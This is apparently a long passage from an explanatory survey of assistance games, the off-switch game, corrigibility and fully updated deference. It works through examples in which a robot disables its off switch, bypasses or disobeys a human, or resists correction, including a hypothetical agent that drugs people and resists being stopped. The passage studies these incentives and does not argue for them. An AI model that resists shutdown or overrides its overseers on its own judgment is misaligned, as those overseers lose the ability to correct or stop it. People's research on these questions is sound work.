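The comparison also overstates the advantage of the pragmatic programs, because the literal ones are weaker than Milli and Dragan's literal robot. The literal programs treat every pattern that fits as equally likely and ignore how many other strings the person could have chosen. Pu and colleagues give a small example with four patterns and four strings. The string 01 fits two of the patterns: a narrow one that fits two of the strings and a broad one that fits all four. The literal program gives the narrow pattern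 50% and the pragmatic program gives it 74%. But someone who picks a fitting string at random is twice as likely to pick 01 if she has the narrow pattern in mind than if she has the broad one. A robot that modeled the person this way would give the narrow pattern 67% without assuming any teaching.

The safer assumption also depends on what people say. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) compared literal and pragmatic interpretations of 2,772 things people had said to teach an artificial learner. Some were instructions for the present situation, and others were descriptions of the rewards. Pragmatic interpretation substantially improved the learner's later rewards after instructions, because the learner could infer the reasons for an instruction and apply them elsewhere. After descriptions, it slightly reduced the rewards, and the learner sometimes drew conclusions that contradicted a description's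 literal meaning.

### Learning which kind of person it is

A robot that could learn from experience how each person communicates would not need to make one assumption about everybody. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tests whether language models can do this. The models built block structures for two speakers, Pia and Lisa, whose instructions sometimes left out a colour or a number. If the speaker has just asked for three red blocks and now wants "a yellow stack", the natural inference is that the stack should also be three blocks high. This inference was always right with Pia, but with Lisa it was right for only four of the twelve incomplete instructions.

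A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a model could give up 5 points to ask one question. Asking therefore guaranteed 5 points, whereas a guess with probability p of being right scored 20p − 10 on average, so asking is better whenever p is below 75%. The best strategy is to learn what each speaker is like, then trust the natural inference with Pia and ask Lisa about all twelve incomplete instructions.

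None of the three models, all from 2025, did this. GPT-5.1 almost never asked either speaker anything and built 73.1% of the structures correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Pia 11.75 questions on average and Lisa 12, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked them 8.5 and 9.5. Yet when Bila and colleagues had the models rate their confidence instead, all three were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions, although Claude only barely. Some of the models evidently detected the difference between the speakers but didn't use it to decide when to ask. People did better in a similar task. Among the 40 participants who asked any questions, questions were more common with Lisa (37.1% of trials) than with Pia (27.5%), even though nobody answered them.

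The speaker can also make the problem easier. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated learners of a small artificial language. Explicit, literal speech helped all the learners, whether or not they reasoned about the speaker, but they needed that reasoning when the speaker left things for them to infer.

### The person a literal robot cannot help

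In reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead judge a robot by how much control it gives a person over the outcome. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives her more control because it responds more to what she does, even if its model of people is inaccurate.

Their block-building example shows what a literal robot can take away from her. Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants shape A (both remaining blocks at the side) and not shape B (one at the side and one on top). After she puts her block at the side, the ceiling on the literal robot's belief in A is

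2b / (1 + b)

The robot builds A only if its belief is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is below 1/3, the robot builds B whatever she does.

The pragmatic robot avoids the ceiling because each shape has its own signal, the side for A and the top for B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a quick method for finding such a code:

1. For each action the human could take, calculate what the literal robot would believe and how it would respond if it occasionally slipped.
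2. For each goal, list the actions that are worth most to her given those responses.
3. Check that no action appears on the lists for two different goals.
4. Check that after each listed action, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known her goal from the start.

If both checks succeed, the robot can tell her goal from her first action, and the pair earns as much as a fully informed team would. No pair of policies can do better, so neither player can gain by changing policy, and one round of reasoning has produced an optimal equilibrium. The work grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. With four goals and six actions for each player, there are 144 combinations.

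Many games fail these checks. The office-supply game fails the one in step 4, because signalling can slightly reduce the human's own reward. The proof also assumes that both players are perfectly rational. When b is below 1/3, the rationality the human needs grows exponentially with the reliability of the imagined literal robot in step 1, because she has less reason to signal when that robot slips less often. A designer can make the code easier for her to find by imagining a fairly erratic literal robot, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do in their simulations.

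Their reward tables make it possible to compare this argument directly with Milli and Dragan's ranking. The following figures are a calculation from those tables and do not appear in either paper. A correctly placed block earns 1 point and a misplaced one loses 1, so the two remaining blocks are worth between −2 and 2. Both robots choose their best action without slips, and the robot correctly believes that 10% of people want A:

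| Human | Robot | Reward if she wants A | Reward if she wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedagogic | pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| pedagogic | literal | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| literal | literal | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| literal | pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |

The averages follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. For any b below 1/3, a literal human earns 2(1 − b) on average with the literal robot and 1 + b with the pragmatic one, so the literal robot is better on average. But it always fails the person who wants A, even if she tries to teach it. The pragmatic robot always gives her what she wants, at the price of failing half the time when a literal human wants B. (Above 1/3, the two robots behave identically.)

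The pragmatic robot does better on average when the share of people who teach is above (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). That threshold is 78% when b = 0.1, and higher when A is rarer. In the tile data, the pedagogic model fitted 70% of the people who were trying to teach, which is somewhat below 78%.

The robots also differ in that the person can learn to prevent only the pragmatic robot's failure. If she wants B, she can learn to put her block on top, and the pragmatic robot will then always get it right. With the literal robot, nothing she learns will help her in that step if she wants A. In a longer task she might have another chance, for example by removing a block, as people did with the Minecraft assistant.

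The literal robot's higher average also depends on its prior being correct. Suppose it still believes only 10% of people want A, but half of them do. With literal humans, it earns 1 point on average, while the pragmatic robot earns 1.5. The pragmatic robot earns more on average whenever more than a third of people want the shape that both robots consider unlikely.

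## Why would a robot that doubts its objective let a rational human switch it off?

If a person's signals fail to get her the right result, she may still be able to stop the robot, as long as it hasn't disabled its off switch. A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable it. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original CIRL paper, puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the robot's only objective is to deliver coffee, and it can't do that while off, it does better by staying on, even without a survival instinct.

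In *The Off Switch*, a talk on this problem, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues explain why a designer cannot solve it by choosing the reward more carefully. Suppose she gives the robot one reward for carrying on and another for being off. If carrying on is worth more, the robot disables the switch. If being off is worth more, it switches itself off at once and is useless. She has to decide which is worth more when she builds the robot, but she added the switch because she doesn't know whether she will want to use it.

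### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., posted in 2016 and published in 2017) gives the robot the same uncertainty in a very small CIRL game. The robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel, which is worth Uₐ to the human. Uₐ is this game's θ, so only the human knows it.

The robot moves first. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch to get past her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait, and she then either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff:

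| Robot's move | She would switch it off | She would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| act at once | Uₐ | Uₐ |
| switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| propose the action and wait | 0 | Uₐ |

Her decision affects the payoff only if the robot waits. Let π(Uₐ) be the probability that she allows an action worth Uₐ. The deference incentive Δ is the value of waiting minus the value of the robot's better alternative:

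Δ = E[π(Uₐ) × Uₐ] − max{E[Uₐ], 0}

Here E is an average over the robot's belief about Uₐ. If Δ is positive, the robot prefers to leave the decision to the human. If Δ is negative, it acts or switches itself off without asking her.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A rational human would allow the action if it is worth 10 and stop it if it is worth −20, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The advantage of waiting over acting at once is Δ = 8 − 4 = 4.

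Compared with acting at once, waiting saves 20 points in the one case in five where the action is harmful, an average gain of 4. Compared with switching itself off, waiting earns 10 points in the other four cases, an average gain of 8. Δ is always the smaller of these two gains:

Δ = min{E[−Uₐ × (1 − π(Uₐ))], E[Uₐ × π(Uₐ)]}

If the robot expects a better result from deferring to the human than from acting at once, it has a reason to leave the switch alone. If it also expects a better result than from switching itself off, it has a reason to stay on and be useful. A designer wants both conditions to hold, and no fixed pair of rewards in the talk's example could achieve that.

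### Her decision as information

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns a rational human, who allows the action whenever Uₐ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. It has two parts:

1. Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes about Uₐ.
2. Δ is positive if the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be harmful.

The proof follows from the formula above. The human stops the action only when it would hurt her and allows it only when it does no harm, so letting her decide is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. If both kinds of outcome are possible, letting her decide is strictly better than either alternative.

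A robot can have reason to let a human switch it off even when it thinks its plan is probably good. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If the assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she would like the hotel, but asking is still worth slightly more than booking, at 40.5 compared with 40.

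The more confident assistant still asks, but Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5. The game assumes, however, that asking carries no penalty. If a question annoys Alice enough to subtract 1 point, the less confident assistant still asks, but the more confident one books the hotel without asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results depend on feedback carrying no penalty.

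Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to a standard result about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average for someone who maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. This is because she can still make the choice she would have made without the information. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's decision whether Uₐ is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know. If someone told the robot this directly, it would act when the action was worth 10 and switch itself off otherwise, earning an average of 8, the same as waiting.

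Neth points out that waiting differs from learning, because a robot that learns the human's opinion can still choose for itself, while a robot that waits lets her choose. If the human is rational and knows Uₐ, the outcome is the same either way, since the robot would choose as she does. The outcomes can differ when her decision is a poor guide to Uₐ.

### A person and a lightning strike

Suppose the human tosses a coin to decide whether to switch the robot off. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 points, less than the 4 from acting at once. Waiting is worse because it commits the robot to accepting the result of the toss. If the robot only learned the result, it could ignore it and still earn 4.

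The same holds for any decision that does not depend on Uₐ. If she allows the action with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × E[Uₐ]. This is a weighted average of the values of acting, E[Uₐ], and switching off, 0, so waiting can at most tie with the better of the two, for example when acting is better and p is 1.

How often a rational human uses the switch matters much less than when she uses it. In the example, she stops the robot 20% of the time. Suppose that lightning would also knock out an unprotected robot 20% of the time. Lightning is just as likely to stop a good action as a harmful one, so staying exposed to it has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for the robot, which should protect itself and get 4 instead. Leaving the switch to the human is worth 8 because she stops only the harmful actions.

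This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human as a player who chooses according to what each outcome is worth to her. She doesn't have to be a pedagogic human, though. The game ends with her decision, so she has no later robot move to influence, and a literal human who does what is best for herself is enough.

### A robot that has no doubts

Corollary 1 states that if the robot is certain of Uₐ, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Let u be the value that the robot is certain of, and let π be the probability that she allows the action. The definition of Δ becomes πu − max{u, 0}, which gives two cases:

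- If u is positive, Δ = −u(1 − π). This is negative unless she is certain to allow the action.
- If u is negative, Δ = πu. This is negative unless she is certain to stop it.

(The paper's printed equation appears to swap these cases. It gives −u(1 − π) for negative u and πu for positive u. Neither could ever be negative, so waiting would be optimal with any human, which contradicts the corollary.)

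For example, if the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, and she would allow it 99% of the time, then Δ is −0.1. The robot bypasses her to avoid the 1% chance that she wrongly stops it. Even if she never made mistakes, Δ would only be 0, and the robot would be indifferent between disabling the switch and keeping it working.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that any penalty for communicating breaks this tie. In its version of the game, the human first tells the robot which option she prefers in a series of comparisons, such as between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her utility from her answers and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. If it is certain of her utility and deferring carries any penalty, it never defers, even to a rational human.

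They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, unlike robots that also tracked their uncertainty. The simulated humans followed the same model as the proofs, so the simulations illustrate the result more than they test it. But they do show how a robot can become certain without good reason. Thirty noisy comparisons don't settle what the human wants, and this robot's design made it ignore the remaining doubt.

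Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot that knows the human's goals may need an off switch, because she may know something about the world that the robot does not. The robot could then choose an action that she knows would be disastrous. Theorem 1 covers this case too, because it only requires uncertainty about what the action is worth, whether the robot is unsure of what she wants or of what will happen.

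### Wanting the switch and not minding it

An older proposal is to make the robot indifferent to the switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that tolerates or assists correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or shut it down, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' control when it builds new systems. The off-switch game covers only whether the robot leaves one switch alone for one decision, which is a small part of corrigibility.

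Soares and colleagues start with an agent that pursues its ordinary goal until someone presses a button, and then gets its utility from shutting down. If shutting down pays too little, the agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it pays too much, the agent will try to get someone to press it. They therefore add a compensating payment whenever someone presses the button:

payment = (expected ordinary utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody presses)

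The agent now expects the same total utility whether or not someone presses the button. It shuts down when someone does, and it will not give up any of its ordinary utility to make a press more or less likely.

However, the agent also won't give up anything to keep the button effective. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, because the compensation makes up for any shutdown utility it loses. By contrast, the robot in the off-switch example expects 8 points with a working switch and 4 without one, so it would give up as many as 4 points to repair a broken switch.

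Indifference can also lead to strange behaviour. Before the button is pressed, the agent plans as if it never will be. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent therefore values this plan at 10 and builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

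According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares's approach can achieve indifference at best, because it treats the human's decision much like the coin toss above, as carrying no information about whether the robot should stop. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, list two other approaches that don't use the human's decision as information: agents that cannot learn that shutdown is possible, and agents that prefer to be off.

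Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about utility is not enough for corrigibility. They describe an agent that is told to maximize people's internal satisfaction and must learn what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. Instead, it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists when they try to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain how to satisfy people, but it will not doubt that satisfaction is the goal, however much they protest. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this problem only because the game assumes that its objective is the human's utility.

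### Five premises

The proof of Theorem 1 is short, so most of the weight falls on its premises. This table changes one premise at a time in the numerical example, where Δ was 4:

| Premise | Change to the example | Best alternative to waiting | Waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared objective | the robot earns 10 whenever the action happens | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| uncertain robot | the robot is certain that the action is worth 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
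| informed human | she knows only the same odds as the robot | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| rational human | she tosses a coin | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| no other source of information | the robot can disable the switch, find out Uₐ and then decide | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The premise that the robot and the human share an objective may be the hardest to satisfy. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting an agent to optimize a human's utility as "a difficult open problem", and proposes a way to make an agent with any goal accept correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points to another approach, Nayebi's 2025 framework, which ranks several utilities in strict order of priority and does not require the robot to be uncertain about preferences. If designers could rely on such methods, they could count on the off switch without first solving the problem of the objective.

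Where the table shows a Δ of 0, the robot no longer has a reason to protect the switch, and any disadvantage to asking makes it prefer to act alone. The problem is mildest when the human is uninformed. A rational human who knows some things the robot doesn't, but lacks other information, can give the robot a positive reason to bypass her.

The argument assumes that the robot has no source of information more reliable than the human's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. This assumption looks fragile for a capable robot, which could learn about people from many sources besides the person holding the switch. If one of these were more reliable than her decision, the robot would do better to disable the switch and consult that source. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise concludes that deference depends on what other information the robot can get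 and on how well its confidence matches the facts.

Neth adds premises about how the robot reasons. Good's theorem requires the robot to maximize expected utility and to be certain that it will update correctly. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer to avoid free information because it might be misled. Exact updating is also too slow for large problems, and a robot that allows for errors in its own updating may sometimes do better not to learn.

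These objections are weaker when her decision takes effect automatically, as in the original game. If the action is worth 10, waiting for a rational human yields 10, the same as acting. If it is worth −20, waiting yields 0, the same as switching off. Waiting is at least as good as either alternative in every case, so even a very cautious robot has no reason to avoid it. Neth accepts that the objection depends on whether the robot must carry out her decision or only hears it and then chooses what to do. But this argument holds only if the human always decides correctly. If she might allow the harmful action or stop the good one, waiting is no longer the best choice in every case.

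## What becomes of deference when the human makes mistakes?

A robot can still have reason to leave the decision to a human who makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes are rare enough. How rare depends mostly on how confident the robot is in its own plan.

In the off-switch example, the robot believes that its action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average, and waiting for a rational human is worth 8. Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or harmful. Waiting is then worth

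0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.2 × ε × (−20) = 8 − 12ε

If the human errs with probability ε, her mistakes lower the robot's expected payoff from waiting from 8 to 8 − 12ε. Stopping good actions accounts for 8ε of the loss, and allowing harmful ones accounts for 4ε. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 4, so waiting is better only if ε is below 1/3.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Highest error rate it tolerates |
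|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12ε | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5ε | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1ε | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01ε | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is almost certain that it should keep driving, so it can tolerate very few human mistakes, and a toddler with a button would make many. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Their concern is the toddler's limited reasoning, so the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

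A confident robot can still tolerate many human mistakes if it thinks being wrong would be terrible. Suppose it is 99% sure that its action is worth +10, but sees a 1% chance of a disaster worth −500. It should then defer to any human who errs less than about 34% of the time, because she might prevent the disaster.

When the possible harm is small, even a very low error rate can make deferring worse than acting. Neth returns to the assistant that is 90% sure Alice would like an expensive hotel, with possible values spread evenly from −10 to 90. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. Her answer could mislead because the assistant mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

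With a 2% rate of misleading answers, the assistant would book the hotel even after asking and hearing her refuse, if it could still choose for itself. It would then be 84% sure that she dislikes the hotel, but a wrong booking would lose her only 5 points on average, while a right one would gain her 45.

### How responsive is she?

People usually notice a disaster more easily than a small disappointment, so a fixed error rate is a crude assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational human, who allows the action with probability

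π(Uₐ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Uₐ/τ))

At a noise level τ of 10, she wrongly stops the +10 action 27% of the time and wrongly allows the −20 action 12% of the time. The robot in the example would wait for her as long as τ stayed below about 19.

Theorem 2 in their paper gives the deference incentive when the robot's belief about Uₐ is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(Uₐ)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

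The last term is a loss. The robot's best guess is to act if μ is positive and to switch itself off if μ is negative. The human overrules the robot when she does the opposite. If she did so at random, like the lightning in the earlier example, each overruling would lose |μ| points on average.

The other term is what the robot gains because her decision to overrule it depends on what the action is worth to her. The slope π′(Uₐ) measures how much more likely she becomes to allow the action as its worth to her rises, and E[π′(Uₐ)] averages that slope over the values of Uₐ the robot thinks possible. The variance σ² multiplies this average because a human who responds to the action's worth is more useful to a robot that is more uncertain about it.

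The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions, E[Uₐ × π(Uₐ)] = μ × E[π(Uₐ)] + σ² × E[π′(Uₐ)]. The left side is the value of waiting. Subtracting max{μ, 0}, the value of the robot's best guess, from both sides gives the theorem.

The robot's belief in the +10/−20 example has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12. For a normal belief with the same mean and spread, the formula gives these values:

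| Human | Gain from her responsiveness | Loss from being overruled | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational (τ = 0) | 4.53 | 1.48 | 3.05 |
| noisy (τ = 10) | 2.74 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| very noisy (τ = 20) | 1.65 | 1.82 | −0.17 |
| tosses a coin | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The rational human overrules the robot 37% of the time and the coin-tosser does so 50% of the time, so the loss changes little. The gain disappears because the noisier human is less likely to overrule the robot at the right times.

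For a noisily rational human, average responsiveness equals E[π(Uₐ) × (1 − π(Uₐ))] / τ. It is low if she is very noisy. It is also low if she almost always makes the same choice, such as switching the robot off whatever it proposes, because the robot then learns very little from her decision. If she is more likely to allow worse actions than better ones, her responsiveness is negative and the robot never waits.

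When μ is 0, the robot favors neither acting nor switching itself off, so it lets any noisily rational human decide. When σ is close to 0, it has almost nothing to gain from consulting her, as in the example of the car with the toddler. When μ is negative and the human is unreliable, the robot switches itself off instead of offering her the choice.

### The price of extra doubt

Uncertainty makes a robot defer, so a designer might be tempted to make the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate a designer building a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how customers' preferences vary, and the robot will receive a noisy signal of what this customer wants. She can make the robot less certain by having it treat the signal as less reliable than it is.

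Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to defer, but beyond a certain point the customer gets less value from the robot. The average value is highest when the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

The earlier example shows one way to lose value. Suppose the robot is justifiably 95% confident and the human errs 20% of the time. Acting at once is worth 8.5 points and waiting is worth 7.4. If the designer artificially lowers the robot's confidence to 80%, it will wait, and she will lose 1.1 points on average.

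In the simulations, the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. A human with an off switch can reject a bad proposal but can't replace it with a better one. Suppose one of the robot's options is worth 10 points and a rational human would stop all the others. A robot that ignores its evidence and proposes an option at random averages 5 points with two options and 1 point with ten. If the evidence identifies the right option 80% of the time, a robot that follows it averages 8 points in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as decisions become more complex.

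Other methods of making robots accept shutdown can also reduce performance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses agents trained to be neutral about how long they run. Such an agent has no reason to avoid shutdown, but it also passes up chances to achieve more by running longer. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax and shows that in some tasks it can be arbitrarily large.

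A designer can instead strengthen deference by making the human's decision more reliable, without making the robot's beliefs less accurate. The robot that is 95% confident would not defer to one person who errs 20% of the time. But if five such people voted and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time, and the robot would wait for their decision.

### Orders in place of a switch

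Milli and colleagues study a setting with many rounds, in each of which a human orders an action and a robot decides whether to carry it out. The human and the robot share a reward, but only the human knows its parameter θ. Her orders are noisily rational, and the robot uses them to learn what she wants.

Obedience, in their terms, is the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with a robot that always obeys:

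autonomy advantage = E[reward of the robot's choice − reward of the ordered action]

When the robot obeys, the difference is zero, so it can only gain an advantage by sometimes disobeying.

A simple example is someone who always prefers tea to coffee but orders the wrong drink 20% of the time. The robot knows her error rate and begins with even odds on which drink she prefers, so it obeys her first order. Each order for tea multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so after two of them the odds are 16 to 1. If she then orders coffee, the odds fall to 4 to 1, and the robot still makes tea. An obedient robot would serve the right drink 80% of the time, while this one will eventually serve it almost every time and follow only about 80% of her orders.

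Milli and colleagues prove three general results:

1. The best robot acts on the average θ under its current belief, and its autonomy advantage is never negative.
2. If a robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, it ends up following orders only when they are optimal. Its advantage approaches the full amount that she loses through her mistakes.
3. The best robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational.

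The third result holds because a rational human's order is best under every θ the robot still considers possible, so it is also best on average. If the human is less rational, a robot that keeps learning will eventually recognise some of her orders as mistakes.

In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the optimal orders. A more erratic human gave the robot more to gain in the end, but it learned more slowly because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

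How a robot learns the human's preferences, θ, affects how obedient it is at the start. A robot can ignore its prior and use the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the θ that makes her orders most probable. It will then follow her first order if some possible θ would make that order the best one and the size of the estimate has a suitable upper limit. No other robot that acts on an estimate of θ is more likely to obey that order. A robot that uses its prior might refuse if its prior makes preferences that favor the order very unlikely.

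Designers can also have the robot obey every order during a trial period, without giving up any of its eventual advantage. Neither measure stops obedience from falling later. The model also assumes that a person's preferences never change, so if the tea drinker one day really wanted coffee, the robot would treat her order as a mistake.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regards this decline as a basic flaw in using uncertainty to make robots accept correction. The robot defers because the human knows something about its objective that it does not. Once it has learned everything it can from her, it no longer has that reason to defer, even if it is still uncertain. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

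The 2022 Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, which includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, illustrates the problem through an AI that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and someone rushes to switch it off. The AI infers that blue paperclips were wrong. If it had to guess between the other two, it might do better to let people take over. But it could also prevent the shutdown, find out which of the two they want, and make that.

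According to Yudkowsky, this can happen before the AI has finished learning. If the AI can foresee that it will one day know all it can and act on that knowledge, it has a reason to protect itself now.

Human error makes the problem worse. In the +10/−20 example, a robot that could block the switch and learn the true value of its action would still earn 8 points on average, while waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time would earn it only 6.8. The robot then has a reason to block the switch whenever learning the value itself lowers its score by less than 1.2 points.

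Russell replied that delaying to learn more is itself an action that people may want to stop. A robot might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes them. Unless it is sure that carrying on is harmless, it should let them decide whether it continues. He also objected that the AI in the example could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero.

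Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to end far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does the right thing but still wouldn't let anyone change it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

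If the robot's model of what the human wants is correct, it should overrule the human's mistakes. In Milli and colleagues' model, the best robot disobeys more as it learns, and this leaves the human better off. A robot that stops deferring once it has learned all it can from the human, a problem known as fully updated deference, is dangerous only if it has learned the wrong thing.

Neth accepts that such a robot is behaving rationally, but thinks this defeats the purpose of the off-switch game, which was to protect people from designers who specify the wrong reward. Once the human can err, whether the robot defers depends on its prior over her preferences, and Neth presumes that a correct prior is as hard to specify as a correct reward.

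Russell thinks that specifying how to learn values is much easier than specifying the values, just as a method for finding square roots is easier to write down than the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a good learning rule would be simpler than a full description of human values, but denies that this helps with shutdown. So Neth may be too pessimistic about how hard the prior is to get right, but Russell's comparison depends on someone having found a method that works.

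Thorstad is more optimistic, because a request to shut down is new evidence. It can alert the robot to a disaster it had thought very unlikely, especially if people can express how strongly they object. The more reliable the robot thinks people are, the more a request should change its beliefs. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that its action is worth +10 rather than −20, and someone tells it to stop. If she errs 5% of the time, the probability of harm rises from 5% to 50%, and the robot should stop even if it is free to refuse. If she errs 20% of the time, the probability rises only to 17%, and the robot should carry on.

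### Other models of a mistaken human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula requires a normally distributed belief and a particular kind of noise. Wängberg and colleagues remove both restrictions by treating the error-prone human as a rational player whose utility function is random. With some probability she has her true utility function u, and otherwise she has −u and prefers the worse option. Since she has only two options, acting rationally on −u is equivalent to making a mistake under u.

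The robot then needs only five numbers to decide what to do: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is harmful, and the probability that she decides correctly in each case. If she wrongly stops good actions with probability ε₁ and wrongly allows harmful ones with probability ε₂, waiting in the usual example is worth

0.8 × (1 − ε₁) × 10 + 0.2 × ε₂ × (−20) = 8 − 8ε₁ − 4ε₂

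(The printed theorem has the probability that she is right about harmful actions where it needs the probability that she is wrong, but the last line of its proof is correct.)

The two kinds of mistake have very different effects. If she stops every harmful action but also nervously stops some good ones, the robot waits only if she stops fewer than half of the good ones. The robot should always wait if she allows every good action, even if she overlooks most harmful ones. For example, if she catches only one harmful action in ten, waiting is worth 4.4 points, compared with 4 for acting at once.

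Benavoli and colleagues find it counterintuitive to model a fallible person as someone who minimises her own utility. With two options, this doesn't affect the calculation, but with three or more, a person who makes a mistake won't necessarily pick the worst one. They also object that the robot in this model never learns her preferences.

In their own signalling game, the same noise affects both the preferences that the human reports and her later decision about the switch. This links the robot's uncertainty to the human's reliability, which are separate in Theorem 2. Noisier reports leave the robot less certain, which favours deferring, but the human's final decision is also less reliable, which favours acting alone. Either effect can be stronger, so the robot has to compare the expected values of deferring and acting alone in each case.

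Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who makes no random errors but cannot tell apart options whose values are too close. If the robot defers to her on such a pair, she might choose either option, so deferring has two possible values. A cautious robot defers only if the lower value is at least as good as its best alternative, while a less cautious robot uses the higher value for this comparison. A robot that is certain of the human's utility always has a reason to bypass her if she makes random errors, but not always if this is her only limitation. When the difference is large enough for her to see, she chooses correctly, and deferring is as good as anything else the robot could do.

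All these models have a single robot. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, add a second. Each robot can take one of two actions or ask a human, who decides rationally with probability p. They call the system corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both robots to ask.

When both robots had the same simple goal and did not know which of two versions of the task they faced, both asked over a clear range of beliefs and values of p. When they also thought that their interests might conflict, as in rock-paper-scissors, a robot sometimes asked more often as the human became less rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues describe such effects as hard to predict by intuition, so a designer cannot assume that the error limits for a single robot will hold for a group.

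### Should the robot always defer?

Few people would want a self-driving car to obey a toddler. Milli and colleagues write that such a car should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Thorstad likewise defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because people may want different behaviour in different situations.

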